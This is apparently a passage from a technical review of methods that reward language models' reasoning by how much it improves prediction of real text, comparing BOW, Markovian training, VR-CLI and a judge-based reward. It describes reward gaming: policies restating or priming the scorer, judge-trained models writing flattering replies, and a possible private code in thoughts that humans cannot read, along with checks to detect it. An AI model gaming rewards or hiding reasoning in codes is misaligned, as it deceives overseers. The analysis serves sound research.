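Shen and colleagues trained on 178 short murder mysteries, using GPT-4.1-mini to pick out about 45,000 words that seemed to need real reasoning to predict. They compared BOW with ordinary next-word training on the same words and with an RPT-like reward of 1 for stating the right word. The table gives averages of the published scores on ten knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

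| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Ordinary next-word training | 62.6 | 36.4 |
| Reward for the exact word | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| BOW | 70.8 | 67.4 |

BOW scored much higher than the other two methods, but mostly because those methods damaged the models. After ordinary training, the Llama model tended to repeat itself instead of answering. Compared with the untrained models, BOW gained 1.2 and 0.3 points. More than half of the Qwen gain came from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

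The researchers also rewrote several benchmarks as next-word questions, which are closer to the training task. BOW beat the untrained models in 10 of 12 comparisons and the exact-word reward in 7 of 12.

Training with the bottleneck also takes more compute. For the Qwen model, a later version of *BOW* reports about 24 GPU-hours with the exact-word reward, 36 with the bottleneck alone and 48 with both the bottleneck and the penalty.

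People then judged thoughts from four versions of the Qwen model on 150 new contexts. They chose the thought that reasoned most thoroughly and the one whose description best matched the word they expected. They could declare ties, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Model | Most thorough (%) | Closest to the expected word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 | 69 |
| Reward for the exact word | 25 | 67 |
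| BOW without the penalty | 52 | 81 |
| BOW | 83 | 41 |

The penalty made thoughts broader but less useful as predictions. After "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the full BOW model concluded that the next word would probably concern the weather, outdoor activities, rolling something up or the speaker's surroundings, or would continue the story, which rules out very little. The annotators' definition of thoroughness included not settling on an answer too early, which is what the penalty trains, so the 83 percent partly measures whether the penalty worked.

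### Markovian training

Viteri and colleagues apply a bottleneck to questions and to ordinary text in the latest version of their 2024 paper, now called *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The policy reads a question and writes a thought of limited length. The same network then predicts the answer from the thought alone. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the thought.

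The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$R = \log p_\theta(Y \mid Z) - \log p_0(Y \mid Z_0)$$

Here θ stands for the trained parameters, p₀ for the original model's probabilities and Z₀ for a thought that the original model wrote for the same question. The training objective is to maximize the average of R over the data, which is the thought's informativeness. The training program samples several thoughts per question, subtracts their average reward from each thought's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. All the thoughts for a question share the same Z₀, so the comparison with the original model cancels in the subtraction, as the no-thought baseline does in other methods.

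Another penalty keeps the policy's thoughts close to what the original model would write. The next table compares Llama 3.1 8B trained this way with a version that could still see the question when predicting the answer.

| Test | Untrained (%) | Question hidden (%) | Question visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
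| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, and by 13.2 on MMLU. The untrained model's MMLU score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain from training probably comes from learning to fit a usable answer into a short thought. The results also vary between models. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K, but only from 0.0 to 0.5 percent on the long sums.

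Sums of fifteen numbers provide the clearest example of a useful change. Before training, the Llama model gave general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups. After training, it wrote out each running total, which gives the scorer the answer and lets a reader check the arithmetic.

### Does the answer depend on the thought?

Viteri and colleagues tested this by damaging between 20 and 100 percent of each thought. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end. They then compared how much the damage hurt prediction in models trained with and without the bottleneck.

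On Wikipedia text, the bottleneck model lost more log-probability on average than the other model at every level of damage, from 0.24 nats more at 20 percent damage to 0.98 more at 100 percent. On questions, it lost 25.0 more percentage points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the long sums, it lost 1.5 points less than the other model, probably because both depended heavily on the running totals.

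Some of this difference follows from the design. When the test deletes the whole thought, one model still has the question and the other has nothing. The results with light damage are more informative, but the two models still have different inputs. A fairer test would show both models the question and then damage their thoughts. That would measure whether training with a bottleneck makes a model rely on its thoughts when it can also see the question.

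In another test, different models scored the same thoughts. As the Llama model trained on GSM8K, its thoughts became more helpful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Mistral's thoughts about Wikipedia also became more helpful to Llama. So the gains can't come entirely from quirks of the model that wrote the thoughts.

Transfer is weaker evidence of how the policy reached the answer. A thought that ends with "the answer is 108" helps GPT-2 whether the policy calculated 108 or remembered it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a bottleneck makes the thought sufficient for the answer but doesn't guarantee that the thought reflects the model's internal computation.

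### What hiding the context encourages

Restating the context earns little when the scorer can already see it. With a bottleneck it can earn most of the reward. Suppose that after an empty thought the scorer gives "408" a probability of one in a million. Repeating "17 × 24 =" raises this to 0.02, a gain of 9.9 nats. Working out the product raises it to 0.90, which adds only 3.8. (The numbers are invented.)

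Repeating the question isn't necessarily harmful when the question is short. Once every thought in a group repeats it, the multiplication determines which thoughts score above average. For a long passage, repetition takes up space the policy could use for reasoning, and many words depend more on the topic than on any inference.

A Wikipedia example from Viteri and colleagues shows this. The context introduces apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, and the text then lists changes such as cell shrinkage and DNA fragmentation. The original model commented on the passage's formal style, while the trained model wrote a shortened copy of the passage under the label "Compressed text".

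Viteri and colleagues treat such compression as the purpose of the design and prompt the model for it. Their main safeguard is a limit on the thought's length. On Wikipedia, the thought has 50 tokens, the context 200 and the target 100, so the thought can't contain either text in full. But the design still rewards a good summary, which may not involve much reasoning.

The limit gives no such protection on questions, where a thought of 50 to 150 tokens can easily hold the answer. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model can't solve a hard problem while reading it, so it has to use the thought to calculate. This is convincing for the long sums, which the untrained model almost always got wrong, but less convincing for a multiple-choice question whose answer the model may remember.

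BOW also allows thoughts to restate the context. Its prompt asks for thoughts that make sense on their own, and the published examples begin by quoting the whole sentence that the policy has to continue. The scorer could then predict from the quotation and ignore the rest of the thought. The later version of *BOW* says that thoughts may include the context, and that the bottleneck requires only that any evidence the scorer uses appear in the thought.

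The policy can also list likely continuations. After "at the aid station she grabbed a bottle of", a thought about a dehydrated runner listed water, sports drink, juice and electrolyte solution. If ten adjectives fit a sentence equally well, a list of all ten can give the scorer all the information in the context about which one comes next, so the list is useful as a prediction even though it isn't a chain of reasoning.

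Shen and colleagues discourage such lists in two ways. They prompt for a description of the possible words unless there are few enough to list, and they use the penalty to discourage committing to too few words. The thoughts about the thunderstorm still listed "window", "curtain" and "tent" inside their broader categories, so the two measures did not remove lists completely.

The scorer also affects how well a list works. After the runner example, Llama gave "water" a probability of 0.76 and "sports" 0.02, while Qwen2.5-7B gave "water" 0.9995. Shen and colleagues chose Llama because it left more probability for the other drinks. The scorer's prior probabilities therefore still affect the reward when the context is hidden.

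### Which model should do the scoring

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) has the policy score its own thoughts. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a frozen snapshot from the start of training as the scorer. These and the other arrangements carry different risks.

| Scorer | Examples | Does it change during training? | Main risk |
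|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Gandhi and colleagues; Viteri and colleagues | At every update | It learns to predict without the thought, or to read a private code |
| A slowly updated copy | NOVER | After a delay | The same, but more slowly |
| A frozen snapshot of the policy | Gurung and Lapata; BOW with a Llama policy | No | It never learns to use better thoughts |
| An unrelated frozen model | BOW with a Qwen policy; Ranard | No | It rewards facts that the policy knew and the scorer didn't |

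RLP mixes these arrangements, since the policy scores its own thoughts and a slowly updated copy supplies only the baseline.

The last row carries the same risk as memorised targets. If the policy can recall the name of a minor river and the scorer can't, thoughts that mention the river can keep getting a large lift without any reasoning, because a frozen scorer never learns the name.

### The two parts of the gradient

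When the policy scores itself, changing its parameters affects both which thoughts it writes and what it predicts after them. The average log-probability of the target is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_Z \pi_\theta(Z \mid X)\, \log p_\theta(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The parameters θ appear in both factors. The product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_Z \nabla \pi_\theta(Z \mid X)\, \log p_\theta(Y \mid X, Z) + \sum_Z \pi_\theta(Z \mid X)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(Y \mid X, Z)$$

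Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, both sums are averages over thoughts that the policy writes:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[(\log p_\theta(Y \mid X, Z) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(Z \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(Y \mid X, Z)\big]$$

The constant b is a baseline, such as the group's average, and doesn't change the expected result. The first expectation, the thought term, makes thoughts that score above the baseline more likely. The second, the prediction term, is ordinary supervised training with a thought in front of the target. It trains the model to predict the real text after whatever thought it wrote, but doesn't train the choice of thought.

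If a training program treats the reward as a fixed number, as RLP does, it includes only the thought term. Gandhi and colleagues use both terms, as do Viteri and colleagues. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses the reward from Gandhi and colleagues as a comparison method but drops the supervised term, so it doesn't test their full method.

Viteri and colleagues also trained models without the prediction term. Accuracy fell from 98.0 to 81.0 percent on the long sums and from 55.5 to 46.6 percent on MMLU, but rose from 57.1 to 62.2 percent on GSM8K. The differences on ARC-Challenge and SVAMP were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Learning to predict an answer from a thought seems to help on some tasks but not on others.

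### Learning to ignore the thought

The prediction term can make thoughts unnecessary if the scorer sees the context. Suppose "408" has a probability of 0.02 after an idle thought and 0.90 after the multiplication, a difference of 3.8 nats. The prediction term trains the model to write "408" after both thoughts. If the model memorises the product, the probabilities might become 0.90 and 0.95. The difference would then be only 0.05 nats, so the thought term would barely reward the multiplication over the idle thought.

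The prediction term is also likely to work faster, because it provides the correct token at every position in the target, while the thought term provides one number for the whole thought. If the target is easy to memorise, the model may memorise it before it learns to produce useful thoughts.

Without its mixing head, Quiet-STaR stopped using its thoughts. The models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on long answers almost stopped writing thoughts and performed about as well as fine-tuning. Both methods trained prediction alongside the thoughts, which fits the explanation, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the prediction term. In the second study, the untrained models already predicted worse after longer thoughts, so the thought term alone would have favoured short ones.

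The ablation by Viteri and colleagues can't settle the question, because their scorer is never given the context and so can't use it in place of the thoughts. A direct test would train two models with the context visible to the scorer, one with the prediction term and one without, and damage their thoughts at regular intervals.

### Learning a private code

The two terms can also reinforce each other. Suppose that, by accident, the policy often begins a thought with "Well" when the context suggests that a share price rose, and with "So" when it suggests a fall. The prediction term then trains the network to expect that "rose" tends to follow "Well", and the thought term rewards the policy for keeping to the pattern. Eventually the prediction could depend on the opening word, even when the rest of the thought doesn't support it.

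Such a code doesn't raise the maximum average lift. Without a leak, the policy can encode only what it worked out from the context, so its predictions may be legitimate. But a person can no longer tell from the thought what the prediction is based on. A bottleneck increases the incentive to use a code, because the policy has to fit a long context into a short thought.

Viteri and colleagues offer three reasons to think their models did not develop a private code. The penalty for departing from the original model's writing discourages strange text, they expect training to find ordinary language more easily than a code, and the thoughts helped other models. Only the last is experimental evidence, and it doesn't rule out a code, because a thought can contain both plain reasoning that helps GPT-2 and a code that helps only the model that wrote it. To detect this, a developer could measure how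 much more the thoughts help the model that wrote them than other models of similar ability, and whether that difference grows during training.

Another check would be to have a second model paraphrase the thought without changing its meaning. Genuine reasoning should keep most of its lift, while a code that depends on particular words should lose it. A code that depends on the order of the facts might survive the paraphrase.

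Freezing the scorer prevents it from developing a code with the policy, because the scorer interprets words as it did before training. The policy can still learn to produce strings that already have a strange effect on the scorer, so freezing removes one route to unreadable thoughts but not all of them.

Freezing the scorer also prevents it from getting better at predicting text after its own thoughts, which models often do badly at first. One compromise, which Ranard tried on long passages, is to train the scorer to use forecasts before freezing it.

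### Scoring plans for a novel

Gurung and Lapata's VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement) shows that a frozen scorer can give a usable signal on very long targets. The policy reads information about a novel, reasons about it and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model measures how much the plan helps it predict the real chapter. The same copy later writes a new chapter from the plan.

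The information includes a sketch of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The synopsis gives the policy some information about the target, because it comes from the chapter that the plan has to help predict. But the scorer gets the same synopsis with and without the plan, so a plan that repeats it should earn little reward. The task is to add useful detail to a known outline, which is easier than predicting what will happen.

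The reward starts from the percentage improvement in perplexity:

$$I = 100 \times \left[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(Y \mid X, Z)}{\text{PPL}(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

Here Z is only the plan, not the reasoning before it. The program turns I into one of four rewards:

| Improvement in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

A 2 percent improvement in perplexity is only 0.02 nats per token, but it adds up to about 40 nats over a 2,000-token chapter. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model worsened perplexity by 0.06 percent on average. The low first threshold lets the policy learn from the few plans that helped slightly.

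The steps also change the incentives for gaming. Copying more of the chapter earns nothing extra once the improvement reaches 2 percent. But the earlier remark that an author writes formal British English, a form of priming worth only 0.01 nats per token, would already earn half the maximum reward. The thresholds depend on the improvement over the no-plan score, so that baseline doesn't simply cancel within a group. Freezing the scorer keeps the baseline from deteriorating during training.

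Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on them. They used 22 books (1,004 chapters) for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. Because they split the data by book, the policy can't do well on the test chapters just by learning the style or plot of the training books.

In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every measure. The alternatives included plans from untrained models and a model fine-tuned on the next chapter. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy. This is better evidence than a rise in the reward, because the readers judged new chapters and never saw the perplexities. It doesn't show whether the plans helped through reasoning about the plot or through general advice on style, since either can improve a chapter.

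### When a judge replaces the likelihood

Gandhi and colleagues compared a likelihood reward with a score from a language model acting as a judge. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next turn in everyday conversations, using 76,052 examples from the DailyDialog dataset. The judge, which was the same kind of model, compared the policy's reply with the real one and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

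The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2 without thoughts and 1.8 with them. But the models became worse at predicting what people had really said. In the table, a win means an annotator preferred the model's reply without knowing which reply was real.

| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no thoughts | −1.72 | 47.25 |
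| Judge, no thoughts | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0 |
| Log-probability, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The models trained with the judge wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of unnecessary detail. The judge rewarded these replies, but the annotators never preferred them. Together, the annotators' preferences and the fall in log-probability show that the models had learned to write what the judge rewarded. The fall in log-probability alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can write good replies while giving the particular reply in the dataset a low probability.

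Thinking made the problem worse because it raised the judge's score and lowered the likelihood further. With the log-probability reward, thinking was associated with better prediction. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that thoughts amplify whatever is rewarded.

The likelihood reward resists this kind of flattery because it scores the real reply, whose wording the policy can't change. The policy can still game the reward through copying and priming, because it controls the thought before the reply. Gandhi and colleagues suggest otherwise when they contrast the likelihood reward with proxy rewards.

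The evidence that thoughts improved the replies is also limited. Two annotators judged 100 examples, so the 2.5-point gap between the thinking model and fine-tuning could easily be chance. The gap in log-probability is larger, but some of it may come from extra training on the real replies. The update used both terms of the gradient and sampled 16 thoughts per context, so the prediction term trained on each reply after 16 different thoughts, while fine-tuning used each reply once per pass. Swapping thoughts between conversations would show how much of the gain depends on what the thoughts say.

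### Scoring a forecast and leaving the reasoning alone

Ranard's scorer reads the short forecast, Z, but not the private reasoning, W, that comes before it. VR-CLI similarly separates the reasoning from the plan, while BOW gives the scorer the entire thought.

When the scorer sees the forecast but not the reasoning W, W is under no direct pressure to suit the scorer. The policy gains nothing by filling W with phrases that prime the scorer or by hiding a code there. It can consider and reject several wrong answers without raising their probabilities in the scorer's prediction. The designer can also limit the length of the forecast, or inspect the forecast for strange text, without restricting how long the policy reasons.

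Showing the scorer only the forecast may also help keep thoughts from shrinking. If a scorer predicts worse after long reasoning, rewarding the whole thought favours short reasoning. A scorer that reads only the forecast avoids this problem, however long W is. Ranard ran no training, so this benefit is still hypothetical.

The reasoning still receives the reward indirectly. In a standard policy-gradient update, the same advantage A applies to both pieces of text:

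$$A\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(W \mid X) + \nabla \log \pi(Z \mid X, W)\big]$$

If a forecast scores well, the update makes every token of the preceding reasoning more likely, so useless phrases can remain here too. Ranard expects this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from rewarding the reasoning's own text.

The policy can also write reasoning, W, that it doesn't use. If it can write the forecast directly from the context, W has no effect on the reward, and the result that Shen and colleagues prove for stated answers applies here too. Hiding W from the scorer gives the policy no incentive to make W honest, readable or necessary. A developer could test whether the policy needs W by truncating it or replacing it with reasoning from another document, then asking for a new forecast. If the forecast stays the same, the policy didn't need the original reasoning.

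The policy can still use the forecast for copying and priming, and a private code can shift there if the scorer learns during training. A short forecast leaves less room for useless text. But a short target still fits, so separating the reasoning from the forecast doesn't stop the policy from earning reward for a correct forecast that came from a leak.
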